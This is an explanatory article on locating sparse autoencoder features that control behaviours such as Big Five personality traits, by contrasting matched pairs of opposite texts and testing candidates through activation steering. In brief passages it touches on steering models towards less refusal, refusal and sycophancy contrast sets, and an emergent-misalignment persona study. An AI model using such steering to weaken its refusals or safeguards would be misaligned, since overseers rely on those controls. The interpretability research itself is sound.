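# Finding sparse autoencoder features that control a behaviour by contrasting opposite examples

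## Sparse autoencoder features and the problem of finding the right one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a coding error or a literary style. But an SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model holds tens of thousands of directions, and training doesn't label them. To make a model more conscientious or less inclined to refuse requests, someone has to find the few directions that control that behaviour.

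One way to find the features that control a behaviour is to run the model on matched texts that show the behaviour and its opposite, and compare which features become active on each side. The researcher then strengthens or weakens the promising ones while the model writes, to see whether the behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) describes this method most fully, with personality traits as the test case.

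### The residual stream and its crowded neurons

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes two updates in turn and adds them back:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

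The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. Since each layer adds its output to the vector, a researcher can also add a vector at any layer, and the later layers will compute with the altered sum.

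Some neurons, the individual units of an MLP, seem to match a single property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the middle layers of several models that looked dedicated to context, such as whether a text is Python code. In the early layers, though, many neurons fired on a large collection of unrelated word sequences. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are poorly suited to controlling a behaviour because turning one up for one meaning turns up the others as well.

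The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on artificial data and showed that this happens when each concept is absent most of the time. The stored directions cannot all be perpendicular, but in a large space they can come close. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, placed 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The most similar pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A space of this size can therefore hold many more nearly perpendicular concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts don't have to line up with single neurons. There is even less reason to expect individual meanings from the 4,096 coordinates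 of the residual stream than from MLP neurons, because no step of the computation singles those coordinates out.

This picture assumes that concepts are directions and that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class both assumptions as hypotheses. They point to representations that no single direction describes well, and to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. A suitable direction for a given behaviour therefore often exists, but is not guaranteed.

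### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The purpose of an SAE is to recover those directions from the model's activity. It takes the residual stream vector *x* for one token at one layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each of *m* features:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ. The maximum with zero (a function called ReLU) means that an activation is either zero or positive, never negative. The second half, the decoder, builds an approximation x̂ of the original vector out of the active features:

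x̂ = a + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ

Here *a* is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature contributes when active. A feature is one entry of this code together with its direction, and the set of all *m* features is the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary has more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. In the smaller Llama Scope SAEs, *m* is 32,768, eight times the vector's 4,096 dimensions.

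Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features. The second term uses a sum as a substitute for the ideal penalty, a count of the active features, because a count stays flat under small changes and gives training no slope to follow. However, the SAE could lower this sum without making the code any sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction. Most designs prevent this by fixing the length of dᵢ at one or by including that length in the penalty.

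Why should dᵢ count as the feature's direction in the model, and not the encoder weights wᵢ? An argument in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is that the encoder only has to detect the feature, and a good detector may draw on signals other than the one of interest. The decoder has to rebuild the activation itself. (Some papers write the decoder directions as rows of a matrix and others as columns, which makes no difference to the method.)

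Penalising the sum also pushes down the activations of features that are plainly present. Several newer designs avoid this. In the Top-K design, which He and colleagues used, the encoder keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. They set K to 50 and, after training, replaced the rule with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 features on average. Whichever design is used, almost every feature is exactly zero on any given token, so a method that contrasts examples can simply record whether each feature fired on a text.

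*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, is the best-known demonstration that these features are more than relabelled neurons. It compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. But the decomposition is imperfect. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and He and colleagues could not interpret about 10% of the features they sampled.

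### Steering with a single feature

Once a researcher has a feature in hand, the most direct test of it is steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Zhang and colleagues use this formula at the layer where the SAE was trained:

new activation = old activation + α × mᵢ × dᵢ

Here mᵢ is the largest activation of feature *i* observed during training, and α is the steering coefficient. Features differ in scale, so multiplying by mᵢ makes α comparable across them. Setting α = 1 adds the feature at its maximum training activation. A negative α subtracts the feature's direction, even though the encoder never outputs a negative activation. The added vector is the same for every token, so one can compute it once, store it, and steer the model without running the SAE.

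Templeton and colleagues had done it differently, by clamping. They split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set the chosen feature's activation to a fixed value *c* inside the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. Writing out the terms shows how the two procedures relate. Everything except feature *i* cancels, and what remains is

new activation = old activation + (c − fᵢ(x)) × dᵢ

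Clamping therefore adds a different amount at each token, depending on how active the feature already was. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 4 and the target is five times that, or 20. The simple formula adds 20 units of the direction at every token. Clamping also adds 20 where the feature is inactive, but only 17 where its activation is already 3. This difference hardly matters when steering is strong, but it matters a good deal when the target is zero, because the simple formula then does nothing, while clamping removes the feature wherever it is active.

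Both procedures usually need values outside the range the model produces on its own. Templeton and colleagues typically worked between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation. At 10 times the maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. At around 100 times, the model typically repeated the same token endlessly. They suspected that single features need such large values because in ordinary text a feature fires alongside several related ones, and steering changes only one of them.

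A model can be steered without an SAE. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computing the steering vector directly from the model's activations. They made two versions of each multiple-choice question, one ending in the answer letter that shows a behaviour and the other in the letter that shows its opposite. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted the negative case from the positive and averaged the differences over all the questions. Since the two versions differ only in the answer letter, the shared content should cancel. To steer the model, they multiplied the averaged difference by a chosen number and added it to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt. CAA produces one dense vector per layer, without separating it into parts.

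### A million features, one behaviour

The steering formula takes the index *i* as given, but finding *i* is the hard part. Llama Scope has a dictionary of 32,768 features for the residual stream at each of the model's 32 layers, or about 1.05 million features in total. The wider dictionaries in the same release bring the total to about 4.2 million. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and about 80,000 features per layer, or more than 5 million in total. A user who wants to steer conscientiousness hopes that one of these features governs it.

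Looking at which features fire on a suitable text still leaves many candidates. With 50 active features per layer, a single token of a story about a diligent employee activates around 1,600 features across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the story has many tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that the most active features on a prompt often related to syntax, punctuation or particular words rather than the concept they were looking for. The dictionary may also lack the wanted feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary Anthropic trained for it, with 34 million features, contained features for only about 60% of them.

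The Qwen Team divide the existing ways of finding a feature into two groups, automatic interpretation and contrastive methods. In automatic interpretation, a program collects the texts that activate each feature most strongly and has a capable language model write a short description of what they share. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 most activating contexts of each feature they sampled. A user can then search the descriptions for words such as "conscientious" or "organised". This suits people who want to browse an autoencoder's features or do not yet know what they are looking for. It is inefficient for a single behaviour, because it means paying for descriptions of a great many features in order to use a handful. The search can also miss a feature related to a broad disposition, because the feature's description may not mention that disposition.

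Contrastive methods start from a behaviour, such as conscientiousness. The user collects one set of texts that clearly show it and another set that do not, or that show its opposite, and runs both through the model and the encoder. The features whose activity differs most between the two sets become candidates. They need no labels at this stage, because the examples define what the user means by conscientiousness. However, the method cannot distinguish conscientiousness from any other consistent difference between the two sets.

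Both routes show what makes a feature fire but not what it does to the model's output. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and yet have no function. Candidates from either route still need to be tested by steering.

### Where the contrastive approach came from

Researchers were comparing labelled examples to locate units inside networks before SAEs existed. The standard technique is probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues restricted the classifier to at most *k* neurons, so that setting *k* = 1 identified the single neuron that best predicts the property. They did this for more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every combination of neurons was infeasible, so they first narrowed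 the candidates with a score that is quick to compute, the difference between a neuron's average activation on texts with the property and on texts without it. Contrastive methods now apply a similar score to SAE features.

They also described how the search can return the wrong neuron. The result depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. Suppose the property is being a politician. If the negative examples are random words, the search may return a neuron for people in general, because few random words refer to people. Using the names of people who are not politicians rules out that neuron, but a neuron for anything political will still pass the test as well as one for politicians.

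CAA applied the paired design to high-order behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. An earlier technique, Activation Addition, used the difference between just two prompts and worked for only some behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce the noise.

At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues then used prompts to search for SAE features. They often started with a single prompt about the concept and inspected the features that fired most strongly. When too many of these responded to grammar or incidental wording, they used a set of prompts, kept the features that fired on all of them, and removed those that also fired on "negative" prompts without the concept. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts. In one case they fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on secure and vulnerable code. For each of seven features that steered well,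 they also built a CAA-style difference vector from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the feature. In two cases the vector steered about as well as the feature, and in the other five only the feature gave useful results. The comparison was informal and used hand-picked successes, and they expected that difference vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

Researchers did most of this searching by hand, trying a few prompts at a time and using automatic labels to help interpret the results. Zhang and colleagues replaced the improvised prompts with hundreds of controlled pairs for each trait and scored every feature in every layer using the same numerical measure. They accepted a feature only after steering with it moved the model's answers in the expected direction.

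## Building pairs of opposite examples

A contrastive search picks up any consistent difference between its two sets of texts, so the sets should differ, as far as possible, only in the behaviour. If the extraverted texts are about parties and the introverted ones are about libraries, a feature for parties will look like a feature for extraversion.

### Why shared content cancels

Zhang and colleagues compare features by activation frequency, the share of texts in a set in which a feature fires at least once. They subtract a feature's frequency on one pole, or end, of a behaviour from its frequency on the opposite pole. In one of their pairs for conscientiousness, a boss is counting on the narrator to finish a project by the end of the day. The narrator meticulously organises the work to meet the deadline in the conscientious text, but procrastinates and dismisses the urgency in the other.

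Imagine three features in the model: one for work deadlines, one for first-person verbs and one for diligent conduct. Both sentences mention the boss and the project, so the deadline feature fires on both. Both narrators say "I", so the grammar feature does too. Only the diligence feature fires on one sentence and not the other. Over 500 pairs on many subjects, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

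| Imaginary feature | Conscientious texts | Unconscientious texts | Frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work deadlines | 60 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 0 |
| First-person verbs | 490 of 500 | 488 of 500 | 0.004 |
| Diligent conduct | 310 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 0.57 |

Features that fire in the shared opening cancel exactly. In a model such as Llama, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two sentences that begin with the same clause produce identical activations until they diverge. A feature that fires in that clause therefore counts once on each side. This can also hide a feature the researcher wants. If the diligence feature already fires on the words about the boss's expectations, it cancels too, and the researcher will miss it.

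The subtraction doesn't use the pairing, because shuffling the texts within each set would leave every frequency unchanged. According to *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), finding features requires labelled texts but not paired answers to a common prompt. Pairs are useful because they guarantee that both sets contain the same mix of subjects. Random sampling from one population would match the mix only on average. Suppose a topic feature fires on a fifth of all texts. With 500 independent texts on each side, its frequency difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and among a million such features the largest chance difference would be around 12 points. This noise disappears when the topic is in a clause that both texts in a pair share.

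The texts in a pair also need to be similar in length, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 2% of tokens will appear in about 33% of 20-token texts and 45% of 30-token texts. If the extraverts in the data write longer texts, many irrelevant features will seem to favour extraversion. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and syntax.

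### The Big Five pairs

Zhang and colleagues took their behaviours from the Big Five, a standard description of human personality. Its traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) and openness to new ideas and experiences. The NEO-PI-R, a widely used questionnaire, divides each trait into six facets. Conscientiousness, for example, includes order, dutifulness and self-discipline. The traits suit a contrastive search because psychologists have described both ends of each in detail.

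The work began with 100 categories of situation from a research dataset that extends the Riverside Situational Q-Sort, a psychological assessment tool. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large language model, read examples from each category and proposed which traits, if any, those situations could bring out. It matched 50 categories to conscientiousness but only 19 to openness.

Three experts then independently chose the facet that each situation illustrated best. Their guidelines favoured situations that force a choice that high and low scorers would make differently. Zhang and colleagues kept a situation if at least two experts agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.93 for openness, 0.82 for extraversion, 0.78 for neuroticism, 0.61 for conscientiousness and 0.60 for agreeableness.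 The lower values probably do limited harm, since pairs from all six facets of a trait go into the same set.

For each remaining situation, the model invented specific scenarios and wrote two sentences about each. Its instructions required both sentences to open with the same clause describing the situation, followed by a first-person reaction from someone who scores high on the facet in one sentence and low in the other. In one pair for extraversion, the narrator is at a karaoke night with friends. The high scorer picks upbeat songs and urges others to join in, while the low scorer watches the performances and sings a few songs at leisure. The finished set has 500 pairs per trait, or 2,500 in all.

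The experts judged the situations before the model wrote these sentences, so the kappa values are not evidence that the sentences match well. In one agreeableness pair, about someone who needs reassurance after a break-up, the warm reaction follows "so" and the detached one follows "but". A single case is harmless, but if the model regularly put "but" before the low scorer's reaction, a feature for that word would separate the two poles. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on paraphrased pairs, but their printed example keeps both conjunctions.

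Zhang and colleagues used stricter instructions in a smaller pilot on cultural values. They took 16 claims from the Individualism-Collectivism Scale, a psychological questionnaire, and had a related Qwen model write 20 scenarios for each, with one individualist and one collectivist reaction per scenario, which gave 320 pairs. They required the first clause to be identical in both sentences and asked the model to keep wording, length, formality and perspective similar in the rest. The pilot shows that the method can be applied to another behaviour with little work, though Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting features with only one question.

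### Separate questions for testing

Zhang and colleagues also wrote 30 open questions, one per facet, to test whether a feature changes what the model writes. They tested each candidate feature on the six questions for its trait. For the order facet, the model has to imagine a situation where minor details matter and say how it would behave. Because the model answers in its own words, a feature that merely detects the sentences in the pairs has no special advantage.

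The questions are not fully independent of the pairs, because both come from the same categories of situation. Some questions also hint at the answer. The one for anxiety calls the situation "potentially anxiety-inducing", which invites talk of anxiety with or without steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) has a stricter rule that test prompts must give a behaviour an occasion to appear without naming it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) holds back 50 prompts for testing, including some that change the topic or genre. Such tests would show more clearly whether a personality feature works outside the situations used to find it.

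### Other sources of contrast

CAA matches its pairs most closely, since the two multiple-choice texts in each pair differ only in the answer letter. But Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the token is "A" or "B", and begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers. If the sycophantic answer were always "A", the contrast would mix the effect of sycophancy with that of the letter. *SteeringSafety* (2025) avoids this by randomising the order of the choices. Even then, choosing a letter is a narrow sample of a behaviour that normally takes sentences to express.

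Free text shows more of the behaviour, but the two examples in a pair are harder to match. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reproduces a typical pair for sentiment, in which one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is not happy because it is raining. A feature for rain or for negation would separate these examples just as well as a feature for mood. A pair for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* is matched even more loosely. One prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about the quarter, so genre and audience change along with formality.

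For refusal, researchers can pair the same requests with both refusing and compliant answers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) combines 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 refusal templates and each of 100 compliance templates. This gives 10,000 examples per side, with the same requests on both sides. However, the refusal side still contains only 100 ways of refusing, and any phrasing common in those templates appears thousands of times.

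Another approach is to have the model act out both a trait and its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) does this using the persona vectors recipe. For each trait, one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) encourages the trait and another encourages its opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under both prompts. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for making sense. The resulting texts are examples of the model's own behaviour rather than descriptions of someone else's. However, the method doesn't control for length, choice of examples or layout, and an answer written in an enthusiastic persona may differ in all three.

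Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed those differences. He had a model write an answer under a neutral system prompt, then fed the identical answer back twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. He compared the activations only on the answer, where the words were the same. Those activations can still reflect the system prompt, because attention brings information forward from earlier tokens. Nadaf also built contrasts for style and topic in the same way, to see how far they explained the result. About 82% of the persona directions lay outside those for style and about 90% outside those for topic, so the persona directions still overlapped measurably with style even though the words were identical.

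Labelled natural text is realistic, but the opposite examples aren't matched. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team searched for toxicity features with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages. Toxic posts may also differ from clean ones in subject, slang and length. Adding more texts reduces chance differences but doesn't remove systematic ones. The Qwen Team found that a tenth of the data recovered about 99% of the classification performance, so sample size was not the main limit. To test whether the features captured more than English vocabulary, they applied those found in English to the other languages. The features worked well in several European languages and much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, which suggests a mixture of general and language-specific signals.

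Taking the opposite examples from two unrelated bodies of text gives the weakest control over other differences between them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models write before an answer, with general web text. One of their sources consists of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. They cut all texts to 64 tokens to control for length, but subject, style and stock words such as "wait" and "let" still differed. Inserting a few words was enough to activate many of the features they found.

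Researchers who have only unpaired texts can try to match them afterwards. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each token's activation from the positive set with the most similar activation from the negative set. This should remove some differences in content, provided that the negative set contains similar content. If the positive set is reasoning texts about mathematics and the negative set is web texts about other subjects, even the closest matches will differ in subject.

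The source of the contrast can also determine which kind of behaviour the resulting vector controls. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking from nine contrasts and tried them on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' answers to questionnaires and their play in two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for reward at growing risk. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking or cautious people clearly shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted play in none of the 40 combinations tested with the games. Vectors built from the model's own bold and cautious moves shifted play in all 16 combinations and barely affected the questionnaire answers. However,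 they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

Direct instructions to take or avoid risk changed both the answers and the play, but much of their effect on play came from surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed those cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect remained. These were dense vectors, so the result may not hold for SAE features. Still, the Big Five pairs are also descriptions of how a certain kind of person reacts, so a search based on them could favour features for talking about a trait over features for acting on it.

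### The words that express the pole

Matching the two texts in a pair cannot remove the words that make one extraverted and the other introverted. This is true of even the strictest text pairs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes 100 pairs per concept built from a template, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences differ only in the last word, which names the pole. A feature for the word "happy" and a feature for happiness would therefore both fire on every positive text and on no negative one.

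Varying the wording of the examples gives some protection against choosing a feature that responds to a single word. Such a feature can fire only on texts that contain the word, so if conscientious narrators organise, plan, check and persevere in different texts, none of those words alone will produce a large frequency difference. The protection fails when a feature responds to a whole family of related words. The agreeableness feature that Zhang and colleagues chose often fired most strongly on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", which we would expect whether it represents kindness or only detects words associated with it.

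Researchers can ask the model that writes the examples to avoid obvious vocabulary. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses templates in which both responses in a pair come from the same instruction. For the positive response, the model has to bring in the concept while trying not to copy words from its definition. This makes the contrast depend less on a few labels, though the model still needs some words to convey the concept.

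Some unwanted differences are even harder to separate because they are part of the behaviour itself. For example, a narrator who ignores a boss's deadline is unconscientious, but is also behaving badly. Most low-conscientiousness examples will have this problem, so the comparison could select a feature for blameworthy conduct in general. Including examples where conscientiousness has a downside, such as a narrator who checks details so carefully that a friend is left waiting, partly addresses this.

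### Behaviours without an opposite

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for behaviours with a built-in opposite, and suggest sentiment, stance and factuality as further applications. Many other behaviours have none. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including imitations of public figures, and its negative prompts elicit "opposite or neutral behavior". Imitating a particular politician has no obvious opposite, so the practical choice is a negative set in which the behaviour is merely absent.

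Using neutral texts instead of opposite ones weakens the cancellation. A feature for social life in general cancels out when extraverted texts are compared with introverted ones, but against neutral texts about cookery or tax it may score as high as a feature for extraversion. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) compares texts on a target topic with general reference text and scores each feature by the difference in its average activation. That is sensible for a topic, where the researcher wants features for the subject matter, but for a disposition it would return those features along with the ones for the disposition.

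Using negative examples that are closer to the positive ones can restore some of the control. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, each containing two versions of the same prompt, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea to single words, which have no natural opposite. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it uses a positive prompt that asks the model to guess a word from the clues money, finance, teller and account. The negative prompt keeps money and finance but replaces teller and account with bonds and reserve. Both prompts now share the general subject of finance, so the contrast between them is closer to the difference between the two words.

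A neutral set also leaves unclear how a model should sound when a researcher subtracts a feature. Introverted texts show the intended result of subtracting an extraversion feature, but the clean texts contrasted with toxic ones may be kind, dull or purely factual. Subtracting a toxicity feature might make the model less toxic, but there is no reason in the data to expect it to become kind.

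## Scoring every feature and choosing candidates

Once the pairs exist, finding candidates is mostly counting. The aim is to cut about a million features down to a list short enough to test by steering.

### The counting procedure

For each trait, Zhang and colleagues start with 500 texts from the high pole and 500 from the low pole. Their model has 8 billion parameters, belongs to the Llama family, and has an SAE for the residual stream at every layer. They proceed as follows:

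1. Run a text through the model and take the residual stream vector of every token at every layer.
2. Pass each vector through the encoder for its layer, which gives an activation for every feature at every token.
3. For each feature, keep only the largest activation it reaches anywhere in the text.
4. On each pole, count the texts in which that maximum is above zero.
5. Divide both counts by 500 and take the absolute difference.
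6. Keep the feature if the difference exceeds a first threshold and the firing rate on at least one pole exceeds a second.

Let pᵢ be the share of high-pole texts on which feature *i* fires and qᵢ the share of low-pole texts. The rule is then

Δᵢ = |pᵢ − qᵢ|

keep feature *i* if Δᵢ > 0.16 and the larger of pᵢ and qᵢ > 0.2

Zhang and colleagues state the first threshold as a count, 80 texts out of 500, or 0.16. Their pilot on cultural values used a slightly stricter threshold of 64 out of 320, or 0.2. Taking the absolute value lets the search return both features that fire mainly on introverted texts and features that fire mainly on extraverted texts. Both kinds are equally useful, since a researcher can add or subtract either.

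A frequency difference of 0.16 is a lenient threshold. Someone who guessed a text's pole from whether the feature fired would be right with probability ½ + Δ/2, which is 58% at the threshold. The second threshold, 0.2 on the larger of the two rates, removes very few features. The difference can't exceed the larger rate, so the second threshold only affects features whose larger rate is between 0.16 and 0.2. For example, suppose the 500 pairs were spread evenly over a trait's six facets. A feature that fired on every text about one facet at one pole, and on nothing else, would have a rate of 0.167 at that pole, so it would pass the first threshold and fail the second. Excluding it seems reasonable if the goal is to control conscientiousness as a whole, but not if controlling orderliness alone would be enough.

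The search takes little compute and memory. It needs one pass over 1,000 short texts per trait, with no training or gradients, and stores only two counts per feature. Encoding a token at all 32 layers with dictionaries of 32,768 features takes about 4.3 billion multiplications, roughly half as many as the model needs to process the token.

Earlier contrasts used a stricter rule. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) looked for the attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention part) that take part in small tasks such as working out who received an object. They wrote positive examples with a clear answer and negative examples in which a changed name removed it. For each head they noted the most active SAE feature on each example, then scored the head by the proportion of its features that appeared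 only on positive examples. They trained their small SAE on ten examples, and the scores recovered the known heads well. But under this rule a feature is excluded if it appears on even one negative example. Among 500 texts about procrastinators, a few are bound to contain a conscientious phrase, which would exclude a good feature but have little effect on a score based on the difference in frequencies.

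### What one maximum per text leaves out

A behaviour often shows in one phrase of a text. If a diligence feature reaches an activation of 5 on the word "meticulously" and has zero activation on the other 24 tokens, its average over the text is only 0.2, while its maximum is 5. Ma and colleagues take the maximum for a similar reason in their study of reasoning features. They say it keeps the strongest activation and is less sensitive to the length of the text and to repetitions of the same cue.

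However, the choice between maximum and average does not affect the frequency difference, because step 4 depends only on whether the feature fired somewhere in the text. SAE activations are never negative, so the average over a text is above zero exactly when the maximum is. The choice does matter for scores that use the size of the activation.

Recording only whether a feature fires on each text loses information, including how strongly it fires. If an enthusiasm feature fires on every text, with an activation of around 6 for extraverts and around 1 for introverts, its frequency difference is zero and the search discards it. Counting very weak activations as firing is less of a problem with SAEs such as Llama Scope, because their encoders set small activations to zero.

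The count also doesn't record where in the text a feature fires. Zhang and colleagues checked this separately by listing the three tokens with the highest activations in each high-pole text. For the conscientiousness feature they chose, the full stop was among the three in nearly every text where the feature fired. The frequency difference doesn't distinguish such a feature from one that fires on "organise" and "deadline".

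*Steering LLMs?* keeps more of this information by recording the share of a text's tokens on which a feature fires. A text counts as positive if the share exceeds a cut-off, and the procedure tries cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and keeps the best. The texts are posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the behaviour is a topic such as baseball. A post mainly about baseball will mention it repeatedly, so a high share separates main topics from passing mentions. This method would not suit the Big Five pairs, because a feature that fires on one token of a 20-token sentence has a share of exactly 0.05, which does not exceed even the lowest cut-off.

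*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) compared the two kinds of pooling on text the model generated. Selecting features by their maximum activation worked better than selecting by their average on tasks whose answers were several tokens long. The paper also set the steering strength from the activations. The maximum made steering too strong on long answers, such as worked mathematics solutions, because a strength suited to one peak was added at every token. The paper therefore used the average for reasoning tasks.

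### The five chosen features on reworded texts

Zhang and colleagues repeated the count after having a language model paraphrase all 500 pairs for each trait. They told it to preserve the pole and to keep the opening clause identical within each pair. In one agreeable text, "kindness and hope" became "compassion and optimism". They then applied the same two thresholds. The table gives the results for the feature they had chosen to represent each trait. The last column is a second score, calculated here from their counts.

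| Trait | High-pole texts (of 500) | Low-pole texts (of 500) | Frequency difference | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 349 | 20 | 0.658 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion | 446 | 148 | 0.596 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 224 | 64 | 0.320 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 252 | 101 | 0.302 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 208 | 113 | 0.190 | 0.03 |

All five features pass, but they differ widely in how well they separate the opposite texts. The conscientiousness feature fires on most texts about diligent people and almost never on the others. The openness feature does not fire on more than half of the open-minded texts, and it fires on more than a fifth of the conventional ones.

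The bits come from a formula in Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Imagine that someone picks a text at random, with equal chances for the two poles, and reveals only whether the feature fired on it. Before hearing this, we have one bit of uncertainty about the pole. The score is the average amount of that uncertainty which the answer removes:

jᵢ = H(mᵢ) − ½ H(pᵢ) − ½ H(qᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

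H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. The quantity jᵢ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feature's firing on the two poles. Morise points out that it equals the mutual information between firing and pole when the two sets are equally likely.

For conscientiousness, p = 0.698, q = 0.04 and m = 0.369. The entropies of m, p and q are 0.950, 0.884 and 0.242 bits, so j = 0.950 − 0.442 − 0.121 = 0.39 bits. For openness, p = 0.416, q = 0.226 and m = 0.321, so j = 0.905 − 0.490 − 0.385 = 0.03 bits. The openness feature has more than a quarter of the conscientiousness feature's frequency difference but only about a thirteenth of its information. When two rates are close together, the information grows roughly with the square of their difference, so weak features look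 even weaker on this scale.

Paraphrasing also affected some features more than others. We can infer how many of the original high-pole texts each feature fired on from the percentages in Zhang and colleagues' token counts. After paraphrasing, the number fell from 322 to 252 for the neuroticism feature, or about a fifth, and from 234 to 208 for the openness feature. It rose slightly for the other three. The neuroticism feature may therefore have responded partly to particular expressions that the paraphrases replaced.

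The replication makes it unlikely that the five features depend on the exact wording of the first set. It is a weaker check on whether they depend on something both sets share, because the scenarios are the same and a paraphrase of a warm reaction still uses warm words. Zhang and colleagues also report only that the five chosen features pass again. Reporting how many of the original candidates passed would have shown how stable the whole search is.

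### Alternatives to the frequency difference

Other researchers use different scoring formulas, most of which include the size of the activation as well as whether the feature fired. In the formulas below, a⁺ and a⁻ are a feature's maximum activations on the positive and negative texts.

The simplest is the mean difference:

mean difference = average of a⁺ − average of a⁻

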